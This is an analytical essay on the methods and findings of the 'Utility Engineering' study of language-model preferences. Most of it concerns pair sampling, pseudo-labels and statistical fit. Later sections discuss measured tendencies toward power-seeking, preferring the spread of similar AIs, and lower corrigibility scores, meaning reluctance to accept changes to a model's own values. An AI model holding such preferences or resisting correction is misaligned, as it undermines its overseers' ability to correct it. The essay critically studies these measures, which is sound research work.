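Mazeika and colleagues describe the program as choosing pairs whose utilities look "most ambiguous or under-sampled", but their algorithm requires both, so a low count alone is also not enough. An asteroid impact that ranks far below everything else has no close partners. Once placed correctly, it can gain comparisons only when the program relaxes the limits or adds random pairs, and with 500 outcomes neither should happen often. Poor early fits sometimes place the asteroid near other outcomes by mistake, which helps a little. If enough outcomes fell behind in comparisons, their pairs would fill the lowest 20% of counts and force the program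 to relax the limits. But each outcome belongs to only 499 pairs, so this would take around 50 such outcomes, not just a handful of catastrophes.

Random pairs also test the fitted utilities on comparisons the program would not otherwise choose. Simple mistakes usually get corrected without them. If the first fit puts a coffee mug much too high, the program compares the mug with better outcomes, the mug loses, and the next fit moves it down. Cycles are harder to find. Suppose the language model prefers the kayak to the parrot, the parrot to the mug, and the mug to the kayak. If other comparisons place the kayak well above the mug, the program has no reason to ask about those two, and the contradiction never enters the data. The random starting edges and the held-out pairs will each catch some of these contradictions.

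Random held-out pairs also protect against a bias in adaptive designs. Jayasinghe and colleagues point out that observations are no longer independent when earlier answers determine the next pair, and they cite a warning from educational testing that adaptive pairing can inflate measures of reliability. They prove that their own estimates converge on the true scores as answers accumulate, provided every pair keeps receiving a share of the comparisons. To meet that condition, their program occasionally picks a pair at random. The proof doesn't cover the program in *Utility Engineering*, which stops after about 7% of the pairs and never repeats one. This is a mild criticism, since a guarantee about unlimited data is of little use for judging a run of 17 rounds.

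### Pseudo-labels

After the last round, the program can add predicted answers for pairs it hasn't asked the language model about. If the fitted utilities give one option in a pair more than some chosen probability of winning, the program adds that option to the data as the winner, which is called a "pseudolabel". It then fits the utilities one last time. Mazeika and colleagues describe this step as optional and list no default for the threshold.

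Pseudo-labels could easily outnumber the real data. Suppose the means follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, each outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the threshold is 95%. About 51,000 pairs would receive a pseudo-label, compared with 9,000 that the language model had judged.

These labels add no new information about the language model, because the program derives them all from utilities it has already fitted. If it recorded the predicted probabilities themselves, the final fit would leave the utilities unchanged. But if it records each predicted winner as certain, a prediction of 96% becomes an observation of 100%, and the final fit moves the two outcomes' utilities further apart or shrinks their variances. This step can therefore stretch the utility scale even when every predicted winner is right.

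When a predicted winner is wrong, the pseudo-label reinforces the mistake. Suppose an outcome with few comparisons, such as Japan granting citizenship to AIs, has too high a fitted utility. The fitted utilities then confidently predict that it beats hundreds of ordinary outcomes. The program records those predictions as wins, which outweigh the few real answers that might have lowered its utility. Similarly, a pseudo-label for the kayak and the mug would record a win for the kayak and so remove from the data the pair on which the language model contradicts the ranking.

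Held-out accuracy can reveal when the fitted utilities predict the wrong winner, but not when the gaps between utilities are stretched. A researcher who wants to use those gaps, for instance to work out how much of one good is worth a given amount of another, has good reason to leave pseudo-labels out.

### Calculating the expected information

Choosing pairs by limits on mean differences and counts is a rule of thumb. Other designs use Bayesian models to calculate how informative the answer to each possible question is likely to be. These models keep a probability distribution over the possible values of every score and update it as answers arrive.

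Mikhailiuk and colleagues developed one such method, called ASAP, for experiments in which people compare the quality of images or videos. For each candidate pair, the program works out what the distributions would look like if the observer chose x, and again if the observer chose y. It measures how far each result is from the current distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and weights the two by the probability of each answer:

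$$I(x,y) = P(x \succ y)\, D_{KL}(\text{new}_x \,\|\, \text{current}) + P(y \succ x)\, D_{KL}(\text{new}_y \,\|\, \text{current})$$

ASAP also gives every item a normal distribution, but the variance has a different meaning from the one in *Utility Engineering*. In ASAP, it represents the researcher's uncertainty about a fixed score, so it shrinks as answers accumulate. In *Utility Engineering*, it represents how much the language model's own valuation of an outcome fluctuates, which collecting more data does not reduce.

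The expected information also equals the entropy of the overall prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions made under each plausible set of scores. Entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain result. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) derives this formula step by step.

Two pairs can both have an overall prediction of 50–50 but differ in how much information an answer should provide. For the first pair, many earlier answers have established a tie, so every plausible set of scores also predicts 50–50. The entropy of the overall prediction and the average entropy within the sets are both 1 bit, so the expected information is zero. For the second pair, half of the plausible sets predict that x wins 95% of the time and the other half predict 5%. The overall entropy is still 1 bit, but the average within the sets is only 0.29 bits, so one answer should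 provide 0.71 bits. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) describes the method as looking for the question on which the plausible parameter values disagree most.

For the Bradley–Terry model, when the remaining uncertainty is small, the expected information is roughly proportional to p(1 − p) × v, where p is the choice probability and v is the variance of the researcher's uncertainty about the gap. The rule in *Utility Engineering* approximates both factors, using small mean differences as a proxy for a high p(1 − p) and low counts as a proxy for a high v. But it applies a separate limit to each, so a high value of one can't make up for a low value of the other. A pair with a choice probability of 0.9 has slightly more expected information than an evenly split pair if its v is three times as large, since 0.09 × 3 is 0.27, compared with 0.25 for the even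 split. The neglected asteroid impact might well be in such a pair, which the limit on mean differences would exclude.

Calculating the expected information takes far more computation. With 500 outcomes there are almost 125,000 pairs and two possible answers to each, so the program must calculate about 250,000 hypothetical updates before it asks a single question. ASAP reduces the work by skipping most of the pairs whose result is obvious and by choosing pairs in batches. Each batch is a minimum spanning tree, the set of pairs that links all the outcomes with the lowest total weight, where a pair has a lower weight if its answer is expected to give more information. For 500 outcomes a batch contains 499 pairs, almost the same as the 500 in *Utility Engineering*, but it includes every outcome at least once. If the program in *Utility Engineering* drew each outcome with equal probability, its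 batch would miss about 67 of them.

*BatchBALD* (2019) notes that researchers usually fill a batch with the questions that score highest individually. If one outcome is very uncertain, many of those questions may concern that outcome, and the first few answers make the rest less useful. *Utility Engineering* draws at random from the qualifying pairs, which reduces this overlap without extra computation. However, its program asks about each chosen pair 20 times at once, even if the first few answers already show that the model clearly favors one outcome.

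Jayasinghe and colleagues take a more practical approach and choose the pair whose answer should most improve the result the researcher wants. They propose three versions of a "knowledge gradient", each based on the effect of a single further answer. The first favours the pair most likely to change the current ranking, the second the pair that should most reduce uncertainty about the items' ranks, and the third the pair that should most increase separation. Separation is one minus the ratio of the scores' average uncertainty (expressed as a variance) to the variance of their means. If the average uncertainty is 0.2 and the means have a variance of 1, the separation is 0.8. To keep the computing manageable, they update the scores with an approximate formula instead of running a full new simulation for every hypothetical answer.

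They argue for these rules with an example of five items. A and B are clearly the best two, but nobody knows which is better. C and E have never been compared, so a rule that picks the most uncertain pair may choose them, even though E has lost so often that C would probably win. The example is convincing for methods that estimate each pair's probability separately, but less so for a fitted utility model, in which E's losses to other items already lower its score and make C the favourite. Their own simulations partly support this, since choosing the most uncertain pair ranked the items best except when the answers were very noisy.

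The choice of target still matters for *Utility Engineering*, because the study uses its utilities for more than a ranking. Claims about how much more a model values one outcome than another depend on the distance between their utilities. A rule that favours changes in rank gives no priority to pairs whose order is already settled, even if that distance is barely known.

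## How many queries did active sampling save?

Mazeika and colleagues asked each model about 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, 93% fewer than a complete survey would need. Little of that saving is due to active sampling, because choosing 8,965 pairs at random would have saved just as many queries. Active sampling can make the estimates more accurate for the same number of queries, but the researchers publish no figure for how much accuracy it added.

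### Compared with asking every pair

At 20 answers per pair, querying 8,965 pairs takes 179,300 calls to a model. Querying every pair would take 2,495,000, or 13.9 times as many. Across the study's 23 models, that is about 4.1 million calls instead of 57 million. These counts exclude the pairs held out for testing. A test set of 1,000 pairs, for example, would add 20,000 calls per model.

For a list of N outcomes and a budget of 2N log₂N pairs, the reduction is

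$$\frac{N(N-1)/2}{2N\log_2 N} = \frac{N-1}{4\log_2 N}$$

The numerator of the last fraction grows in proportion to the length of the list, while the denominator barely grows, so active sampling helps far more with long lists than with short ones.

| Outcomes | All pairs | Budget of 2N log₂N, rounded down | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,225 | 564 | 2.2-fold |
| 144 | 10,296 | 2,064 | 5.0-fold |
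| 500 | 124,750 | 8,965 | 13.9-fold |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 19,931 | 25.1-fold |

With fewer than 18 outcomes, the budget is larger than the number of pairs. A complete survey is feasible even with 144 outcomes. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) made ten calls for each of the 10,296 pairs.

The reduction is possible because the utility model can predict the answers for pairs that were not queried. It can also do this from randomly chosen pairs, since a random sample of 8,965 would almost certainly link all the outcomes.

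### Compared with a random sample of the same size

Mazeika and colleagues write that their procedure "achieves higher accuracy than random sampling for the same query budget" and cite an appendix in support. In both versions of the paper, that appendix describes the algorithm, but no appendix gives an accuracy for random sampling. The researchers may well have run the comparison, but readers can't tell how large the gain was.

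A rough calculation suggests that the saving could be small. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that the means follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and each outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5. In the Thurstonian model, an answer about a random pair then gives on average about half as much information about the gap between the two means as an answer about a near-tie. Random sampling would therefore need roughly twice as many pairs to order neighbouring outcomes equally well. If the language model were more decisive, with an average confidence of 90% on random pairs, random sampling would need nearly three times as many.

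Doubling the information improves accuracy only slightly when there are already many queries. Each outcome appears in about 720 answers, so the estimated gap between two outcomes has a standard error of about 0.07 if the queried pairs are random and 0.05 if they are near-ties. With these errors, the fitted utilities would put 1.5% and 1.1% of random pairs, respectively, in the wrong order. On these assumptions, close pairs would cause even a perfect ranking to miss about 4% of the test pairs, and the measured advantage of active sampling would shrink to around 0.1 percentage points.

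With a tenth of the answers, the two error rates would be 4.7% and 3.4%, so active sampling would matter more to a researcher with little money. The calculation assumes that the variances are known and that the Thurstonian model is correct. GPT-4o's held-out accuracy of 92.0% is lower than the calculation would predict, probably in part because its answers don't fit any single set of utilities, a problem that asking about more near-ties wouldn't necessarily fix.

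Near-ties also have a drawback for measuring distances. They link each outcome to its neighbours, so the gap between a coffee mug and 500,000 dollars has to be estimated by adding up many small gaps, and the errors accumulate. Many random pairs are moderately far apart, so they cover the same distance in fewer steps. Active sampling could therefore improve the order of the outcomes while measuring long distances no better than random sampling, or slightly worse.

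### The minimum for a consistent model

Suppose a model's answers all agreed with one ranking of 500 outcomes. There are 500! possible rankings (500 × 499 × 498 × ... × 1), and no answer is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those that remain. So no method can guarantee finding the right ranking with fewer than log₂(500!) answers, or about 3,768. *Utility Engineering* used 2.4 times that many pairs and 48 times that many answers.

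Efficient sorting algorithms come close to this minimum. Quicksort, for example, picks an outcome at random, compares every other outcome with it, splits them into those that won and those that lost, and repeats this on each group. If the answers are consistent, it sorts 500 outcomes in about 4,800 comparisons on average.

Random selection does far worse by this standard. When every answer is consistent, the only way to learn which of two neighbours in the ranking is better is to compare them directly, because every other outcome either beats both or loses to both. A random 7.2% of the pairs contains only about 36 of the 499 neighbouring pairs. Maystre and Grossglauser (2015) give the general result in *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning*. To rank n outcomes, random selection needs at least on the order of n² comparisons, while sorting needs on the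 order of n log n.

A real model's answers to the same question vary, which makes random pairs more useful than this suggests. If the kayak beats the mug in 98% of answers and the parrot beats the mug in 87%, a researcher can rank the kayak above the parrot without comparing them. But the variation also makes an exact ranking unattainable in practice. If 500 outcomes are spread evenly between −3 and 3, which is about the range of the utilities in *Utility Engineering*, neighbours are 0.012 apart. With standard deviations of 0.5, the outcome with the higher utility wins 50.7% of the time, and a researcher would need around 15,000 answers about that pair to identify the higher one with 95% confidence. Both the minimum of 3,768 and the n² result are for a complete and exact ranking, which no study of language models has needed.

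### Measured comparisons

The clearest experimental evidence against random sampling comes from Maystre and Grossglauser, who tested a simple active method that sorts the items repeatedly with Quicksort until the comparison budget runs out. On three datasets, every active method they tried needed noticeably fewer comparisons than random sampling to produce a good ranking. Repeated sorting did as well as the leading alternatives and took about as little computing as picking pairs at random. None of the data came from language models, which could not yet answer such questions.

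They also measure error by displacement, the number of places by which each item misses its true rank, added up over all items. They show that if answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, a single run of Quicksort has an expected displacement of at most 2nλ(λ + 1), where λ is the number of items per unit of Bradley–Terry score. For a fixed λ, no method that compares each pair at most once can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

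The guarantee is strong for a long list of well-separated items, but uninformative for items as closely spaced as those in *Utility Engineering*. Under the assumptions above, the 500 outcomes span about 14 units of Bradley–Terry score, so λ is about 35 and the bound on total displacement is over 1.2 million places. Even a completely reversed ranking has a total displacement of only 125,000. In the researchers' simulations, the error grew roughly in proportion to λ rather than λ², so Quicksort does better in practice than the bound implies.

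The assumption of a fixed λ also favours active methods. Under it, the range of scores widens as the list grows, so the two outcomes in a random pair from a long list nearly always have very different scores, and a researcher learns almost nothing from the answer. But adding outcomes to a list of kayaks, taxes and news events would mostly fill in the existing range. Random sampling is also a respectable baseline, since Maystre and Grossglauser cite results showing that uniform random choice is essentially optimal when a researcher has to fix all the pairs in advance.

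In more recent simulations by Jayasinghe and colleagues, choosing the most uncertain pair worked best except at the highest noise levels, where their separation rule ranked the items better. They also cite a study of comparisons of pupils' work by Gray and colleagues, in which choosing uncertain pairs clearly beat both random selection and a fixed rota of pairs. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports consistent gains over existing methods in training reward models, which predict the responses that people prefer. A reward model learns from the text of the responses, so one comparison can improve its predictions for responses nobody has compared. *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own parameters, so these gains may not carry over to it.

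A result from Jayasinghe and colleagues suggests that many query budgets are larger than necessary. When they replaced 30% of the answers with coin tosses at moderate noise, the ranking hardly got worse. This makes sense because random answers pull every choice probability towards 0.5 without changing which side of 0.5 it is on. But they also distort the estimated distances between utilities. A choice probability of 0.98 becomes 0.84, which cuts the apparent utility gap by more than half, while the gap behind a probability of 0.60 shrinks by only about 30%.

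An analysis of 101 datasets from educational assessment found that about ten comparisons per item are generally enough for a reliable scale. For 500 outcomes that would be 2,500 answers, since each comparison involves two outcomes. This is about one seventieth of the number in *Utility Engineering*. The rule may not transfer from pupils' essays to outcomes such as asteroid impacts, and reliable distances probably need more answers than a reliable ranking. Still, it suggests that much of the total in *Utility Engineering* comes from collecting 20 answers per pair.

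### More pairs or more repeats

A researcher with 179,300 calls can ask about 8,965 pairs 20 times each or about 89,650 pairs twice each. The two plans would give equally precise utilities if the utility model described every pair perfectly and all the pairs were equally informative. In practice, some pairs deviate from the utility model, because a language model may react oddly to a particular combination of outcomes. Asking about more pairs averages out these deviations, while repeating a question only measures the deviation for that pair more precisely.

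Suppose the differences between the true choice probabilities and the model's predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.1, and most pairs are close to 50–50. The last column below shows the resulting standard error in one outcome's average choice probability.

| Answers per pair | Pairs asked | Share of all pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8,965 | 7% | 0.025 |
| 10 | 17,930 | 14% | 0.022 |
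| 2 | 89,650 | 72% | 0.019 |

Asking for two answers per pair instead of 20 reduces the error by more than a fifth without adding queries. It also reduces how much active sampling can help, because a program that asks about 72% of the pairs can skip only 28%.

Repeating a query is useful because two answers, one in each order, can't distinguish indifference from a 70–30 preference and are too few for average confidence to mean anything. Mazeika and colleagues saw little change in the utilities beyond 20 answers per pair, but they also found that GPT-4o's fitted means are more sensitive to the number of answers than to temperature. These findings are compatible if the sensitivity appears mainly below 20 answers. Neither experiment held the total number of calls fixed, so we can't tell from them how best to allocate a limited number.

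Anyone running an open-source model can avoid repeated queries by reading the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly. One call with the options in each order then gives the choice probability without sampling error, so the 8,965 pairs need 17,930 calls instead of 179,300. That tenfold reduction is probably larger than any saving from actively choosing pairs. It isn't always available for proprietary models, whose developers decide how much of this information to release.

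When a model's answer probabilities can be read directly, as with open-source models, comparing all 124,750 pairs would take two calls per pair, or 249,500 in total. That is only 39% more than *Utility Engineering* used for each model, so the case for comparing only a sample of pairs is much weaker for open-source models.

### Testing on randomly drawn pairs

A fair comparison tests both samplers on the same pairs, drawn at random from the whole list. The pairs that an active sampler picks are unusually hard to predict. When two outcomes' utilities are less than 0.18 apart, with the standard deviations used above, the model picks the better outcome about 55% of the time on average. Even a perfect ranking would match the majority of 20 answers in only about 60% of those pairs, compared with about 96% of random pairs. If each sampler were tested on the pairs it picked, random sampling would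 look much more accurate even if its utility estimates were worse.

The conference version of *Utility Engineering* specifies that evaluation always uses randomly drawn, held-out pairs. The earlier version calls the pairs "held-out" but doesn't describe how the researchers drew them. The conference version's rule doesn't cover average confidence. If Mazeika and colleagues calculated average confidence over the pairs the sampler chose, the same model would seem less decisive under active sampling than under random sampling.

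Many random test pairs are lopsided, and almost any sensible fit predicts those correctly, so overall accuracy on random pairs obscures the differences between samplers. Reporting accuracy separately for close, medium and distant pairs, along with the cross-entropy, would help.

### An experiment to measure the gain

The simplest way to measure the gain is to collect answers to every pair once, then replay different samplers on the stored data. The program looks up the answer to each pair a sampler selects, so testing another sampler requires no further model calls. The algorithm in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) already collects such data by putting every pair to a model in both orders and in several wordings. The education study's 10,296 pairs would also work. For that study's 144 outcomes, the default settings of *Utility Engineering* would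 use 2,144 pairs and leave 8,152 for testing. However, short lists force the program to relax its limits, so a result for 144 outcomes could understate the gain for 500.

For 500 outcomes, a researcher could read several open-source models' probabilities for every pair in both orders and set aside 10,000 random pairs as a test set. At least three samplers could then draw from the remaining pairs: the one in *Utility Engineering*, repeated sorting, and a random design that puts every outcome in the same number of pairs. The random design balances the comparison counts without using any of the models' answers. If the *Utility Engineering* sampler were compared only with unbalanced random pairs, a benefit that might come from balance alone would be attributed to choosing near-ties.

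All samplers should use the same fitting program, without pseudo-labels, at budgets from about 1,000 to 20,000 pairs. The replay would draw 20 answers from each stored probability to match the original study. Several runs from different starting graphs would show how much of any difference is due to chance. The models should also vary in how decisive they are, since Jayasinghe and colleagues found that the best rule depends on the amount of noise.

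A test set of 10,000 pairs is large enough to detect small differences in accuracy. Suppose the active fit and the random fit disagree about 200 of the pairs, and the active fit is right on 120 and the random fit on 80. Their accuracy differs by only 0.4 percentage points, but a split that uneven would rarely arise by chance. The researcher could also compare each fit with one made from all the non-test pairs, to check the distances between utilities as well as their order.

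The most useful result would be how many random pairs it takes to match the accuracy of 8,965 actively chosen ones. If it took 18,000, active sampling would have saved about 180,000 calls per model, at 20 answers per pair. If it took 9,500, the saving would be about 11,000 calls, and most researchers could reasonably choose pairs at random.

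## What did the fitted utilities show about models' values?

The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o's answers predict most of its answers to new pairs. The table compares GPT-4o with a simulated model that answers at random. The last column gives each measure's correlation with MMLU scores across the study's models. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects.

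| Measure | GPT-4o | Random answers | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 92.0% | 50.3% | 0.756 |
| Average confidence | 90.3% | 58.7% | 0.873 |
| Chance that three outcomes form a cycle | 2.5% | 33% | −0.787 (on a log scale) |

The percentages in the table come from the paper's published logarithms of cycle probability, which are in base 10 according to an axis label. Mazeika and colleagues write that the probability of a cycle falls below 1% in the largest models, a group that evidently doesn't include GPT-4o.

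Random answers are easy to beat, since even the program that picks outcomes alphabetically would beat them. High accuracy is also common in later work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), all 28 fits, each for one model and one subject area, exceeded 85% accuracy on held-out pairs. The claim that value systems emerge as models grow therefore depends mainly on the trend with MMLU.

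### Coherence and capability

The study's 23 models are probably not fully independent, because models from one family share much of their training data and methods. Of the 21 models in the paper's comparison of utilities, 15 belong to the Llama or Qwen2.5 families. If all 23 were independent, a correlation of 0.756 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.50 to 0.89, making chance an unlikely explanation. The interval would widen to 0.24 to 0.94 if they were equivalent to ten independent models.

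Even a precise correlation between MMLU scores and consistency wouldn't identify the cause. Models with high MMLU scores are usually larger, trained on more text and better at following instructions, and any of these could make their answers more consistent.

Both measurements also depend on the ability to match letters to texts, since MMLU questions and forced-choice prompts each present a few short texts and require a letter as the answer. A small model that can't do this reliably will do badly on both. If it answers "A" most of the time, its fitted utilities will look random, whatever it might have preferred in a format it could handle.

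Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking the same models a factual question about the same pairs, such as which event would affect more people. If the factual rankings became coherent at the same rate as the preferences, the trend would mostly reflect better reading comprehension. Mazeika and colleagues do not report running this control.

Some indirect evidence comes from newer models. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between two questions or two work tasks and then start on the one they chose. Cycles in their choices between questions were rarer in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67.

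The researchers then dropped the models that strongly favoured one position on the page. For questions, the correlation weakened only to −0.60, although the rank correlation weakened to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. For work tasks, the correlation weakened to −0.25 across the 13 remaining models. This suggests that part of the trend comes from weak models' tendency to choose by position. It doesn't show that the trend is an artefact, because dropping these models also removes many of the weakest ones, which would bring the correlation closer to zero anyway.

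Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures because cyclical choices are incoherent whatever causes them. This is reasonable for describing behaviour but less convincing as support for emerging values, because a model that stops favouring "A" has become better at answering the question but may not have acquired any new preferences.

### Lotteries and means to an end

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities follow decision theory when outcomes are uncertain. They fitted utilities to both lotteries and ordinary outcomes, then compared each lottery's utility with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. For example, if receiving $100 has a utility of 0.4 and receiving nothing has a utility of −0.8, an even chance of either should have a utility of −0.2. The average absolute error fell from roughly 1.0 in the weakest models to roughly 0.3 in the strongest,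 and its correlation with models' MMLU scores was −0.874.

This test is more demanding than held-out accuracy because it concerns the distances between utilities. Close agreement between the distances estimated from lotteries and those estimated from choice frequencies would be good evidence that the distances are meaningful.

An error of 0.3 is hard to interpret without a baseline, though. A useful baseline would be a model that places a lottery between its worst and best prizes but ignores the probabilities. In the example, a model that chose a point between the two prizes at random would also have an average error of 0.3.

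The researchers repeated the test with events whose probabilities the prompt didn't state. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should equal the average over the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. The error fell with capability here too, though less steadily (correlation −0.676). Arithmetic on stated percentages can't explain this. But the calculation needs the probability the model assigns to each candidate, and a wrong assumption about those probabilities would look like a failure to average.

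Another experiment tested whether models value some states as means to an end. It used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states, two end states and a probability for each path between them. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't. Hard work gives him a 70% chance of promotion and a 30% chance of burning out and leaving. Without it, the chances are 20% and, oddly, 80%. If promotion is worth 1 and burnout −1, working hard should be worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and not working hard 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

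The researchers measured how far each model's four utilities were from the best-fitting set of this kind. The error tended to be smaller in models with higher MMLU scores (correlation −0.556). When they substituted unrealistic probabilities, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the error was much larger and had almost no correlation with MMLU (0.134).

That control shows that the measure doesn't fit just any set of utilities, but it doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. A model might rate "Bob works hard" highly because diligence sounds admirable, regardless of whether it leads to a promotion. Its utilities would then fit the realistic probabilities but not the reversed ones, as observed. A stronger test would describe an unfamiliar action, tell the model what it leads to, and check whether the action's utility changes when the stated consequences do.

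### Agreement between models

More capable models have more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues call this "utility convergence" and suggest that overlapping training data causes it. They compared the utilities of every pair of models. They also grouped each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score and measured how much utilities varied within the group. This variation correlated with MMLU score at −0.976, the strongest correlation in the paper.

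Part of that strength comes from the calculation. Models next to each other in the MMLU ranking belong to largely the same groups of five, so their plotted points can't differ much and form a smooth line. Noise also contributes. If two models had identical values but half the variance in each one's fitted utilities was noise, their utilities would have a correlation of only 0.5. As the models became more consistent, this correlation would rise towards 1 even though their values stayed the same.

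In the work-task results from Wang and colleagues, weaker models tended to agree with other weaker models, and stronger models with other stronger ones. If weaker models had the same preferences as stronger ones plus more noise, two weak models should agree less with each other than either does with a strong one. Noise alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the differences, and some preferences probably change with capability.

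Wang and colleagues also found that agreement between models depends on the subject. The median rank correlation between two models was about 0.79 for types of question but around 0.5 to 0.6 for sectors of the economy, and several pairs of models had correlations near zero.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the models were similar in several areas, including political opinions. They fitted utilities for 150 US policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. For comparison, they had Llama 3.3 70B answer as more than 30 politicians and party averages, with prompts that began with lines such as "You are Joe Biden." They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the sets of utilities differ most. The main direction separated left from right and accounted for 74.0% of the variation, and the next accounted for 8.8%. Most of the language models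 were clustered in a small region, which the researchers consider consistent with earlier reports that language models give left-leaning answers.

The politicians' positions on this map reflect one model's impressions of them, based on information up to December 2023. The politicians also outnumber the language models, so they largely determine the map's main direction. The map is better evidence that the language models resemble each other than of how close any of them is to the real Joe Biden.

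The simulated politicians also complicate the claim that coherent utilities reveal a model's own values. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. Utilities fitted to mostly random answers couldn't reach a correlation of 0.98, so the role-played answers must have been orderly. A short instruction can therefore replace one orderly ranking with a very different one. The default ranking may likewise belong to the helpful assistant that developers train the model to portray. That ranking would still matter because most people use that assistant, but it would be less deeply fixed than the phrase "value system" implies.

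### Time, power and changes of values

To study patience, the researchers offered models a choice between 1,000 dollars now and between 500 and 30,000 dollars after a delay of one to 60 months. For each delay they estimated the later sum that a model finds equal to 1,000 dollars now. If it takes 2,000 dollars in a year to match, a dollar a year away is worth 50 cents. They then compared two standard curves. Exponential discounting reduces value by the same percentage every month. Hyperbolic discounting, which describes people better, usually takes the form

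$$D(n) = \frac{1}{1 + kn}$$

where n is the delay in months and k is the rate of discounting. With k = 0.1, 1,000 dollars is worth 455 dollars a year ahead and 143 dollars five years ahead. An exponential curve that also gives 455 dollars after one year gives only 19 dollars after five.

GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve. Across models, the hyperbolic curve's error fell as MMLU scores rose (correlation −0.576). Mazeika and colleagues add that exponential curves fit more capable models worse, but that correlation is only 0.093, which is practically no trend. The results cover only models whose answers produced a consistent curve, because they excluded the rest.

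The paper concludes that the models place considerable weight on the future. That doesn't follow from the curve's hyperbolic shape, because a hyperbolic discounter with a large discount rate k cares very little about next year. Hyperbolic discounting also causes preference reversals. With k = 0.1 per month, a model would take 1,000 dollars now over 1,500 dollars in a year, since the larger sum is worth only 682 dollars to it now. If both payments were delayed by five more years, it would choose the 1,500 dollars. This inconsistency is common in humans, and models trained on human writing may be reproducing it.

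To measure power-seeking, the researchers scored each of the 500 outcomes by how much personal power it would give an AI, and correlated those scores with each model's utilities. For coercive power, this correlation tended to be lower in more capable models (its own correlation with MMLU score was −0.636). For non-coercive power, there was no clear trend (0.120). The paper describes the correlations between utilities and non-coercive power as low in the main text but "moderately high" in an appendix.

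A positive correlation between an outcome's utility and the power it confers doesn't show that a model prefers the outcome because of that power. Receiving 500,000 dollars or becoming Google's Chief Technology Officer confers power, but most people would welcome either for other reasons. To isolate the effect of power, researchers would need pairs of outcomes that are equally attractive except in how much control they give.

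The same problem affects a test of "fitness", meaning a preference for the spread of similar AIs. Each outcome's score was the similarity of the copies multiplied by how much the outcome would help them spread. Some models' utilities correlated with these scores at above 0.5. The main text reports that fitness correlations increase with scale, but the trend is only 0.198, and with 23 models, zero is well inside the confidence interval.

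The corrigibility test examined whether models accept changes to their own values. The researchers described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes, such as falling poverty and an asteroid impact, had flipped. The severity of a flip is the gap between the model's current utilities for the two outcomes. A model's corrigibility score is the correlation between severity and the utility it assigns to these futures, so a negative score means that it tends to assign lower utility to larger changes. Corrigibility scores fell as MMLU scores rose (correlation −0.640).

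A large gap usually means that one outcome is much worse than the other, so the most severe flips describe a model that has come to prefer catastrophes. Almost anyone would dislike that future, even someone happy to accept correction. Noise would also pull weak models' scores towards zero, which could account for some of the trend. Mazeika and colleagues say the results don't show that current models actively resist changes to their values. Asking models about changes that developers might want, and giving the reason for each, would test corrigibility more directly.

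### Reading utilities from activations

Besides fitting utilities to models' answers, Mazeika and colleagues looked for them in models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They trained linear probes, which multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results, to predict the mean and variance of an outcome's utility from the model's activations for that outcome alone. The probes were barely better than chance for Llama 3.2 1B, but for Llama 3.3 70B they were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the answers.

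The probe is given a large model's activations for one outcome at a time, so its success means that those activations contain information about how the outcome will fare in comparisons. But the information could be something simpler that correlates with utility, such as how positive the text sounds. A probe also can't show whether the network uses the information when it chooses.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a more thorough test. The researchers asked Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B which of two tasks to complete, presented in random order, and fitted a utility to each task. They trained a probe on 4,000 tasks and tested it on another 1,000 from an independent run. They also checked whether the probe's output changed when the model's evaluation of a task changed, and whether pushing the activations along the probe's direction altered the model's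 choices. They conclude that the direction represents evaluation. The last test matters most for this conclusion, because a direction that was only correlated with preference would probably have little effect on choices.

### Training towards a simulated citizen assembly

Mazeika and colleagues proposed changing a model's utilities as well as measuring them. They aimed to match the preferences of a simulated citizen assembly, in which Llama 3.3 70B answered as people with profiles drawn from US census data. Six simulated citizens voted on each of 12,746 questions about pairs of outcomes. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose each outcome with a probability equal to its share of the votes, such as 0.83 if five of the six citizens chose it. To preserve the model's other abilities, they added a penalty for changes in its internal activations.

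On 2,550 questions left out of training, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its political position also moved away from those of the other models. It named its highest-utility answer on 30.0% of open-ended questions, down from 36.6%.

The test questions were new, but their outcomes also appeared in the training questions. Each of the 373 outcomes appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so a model could answer most test questions by learning a score for each outcome. Six votes are also a small sample. If citizens favour an outcome 60% of the time, six independent votes produce a majority for the other outcome 18% of the time and a tie 28% of the time.

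The assembly is also a doubtful standard for public opinion. Its members voted separately and never deliberated, although deliberation is the main purpose of a real citizens' assembly. In the prompt, the researchers told simulated Democrats not to assume far-left views and simulated Republicans not to assume moderate ones, which probably moved the result to the right. They call the experiment a proof of concept, and it does show that ordinary fine-tuning can change fitted utilities substantially.

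### An education study with every pair

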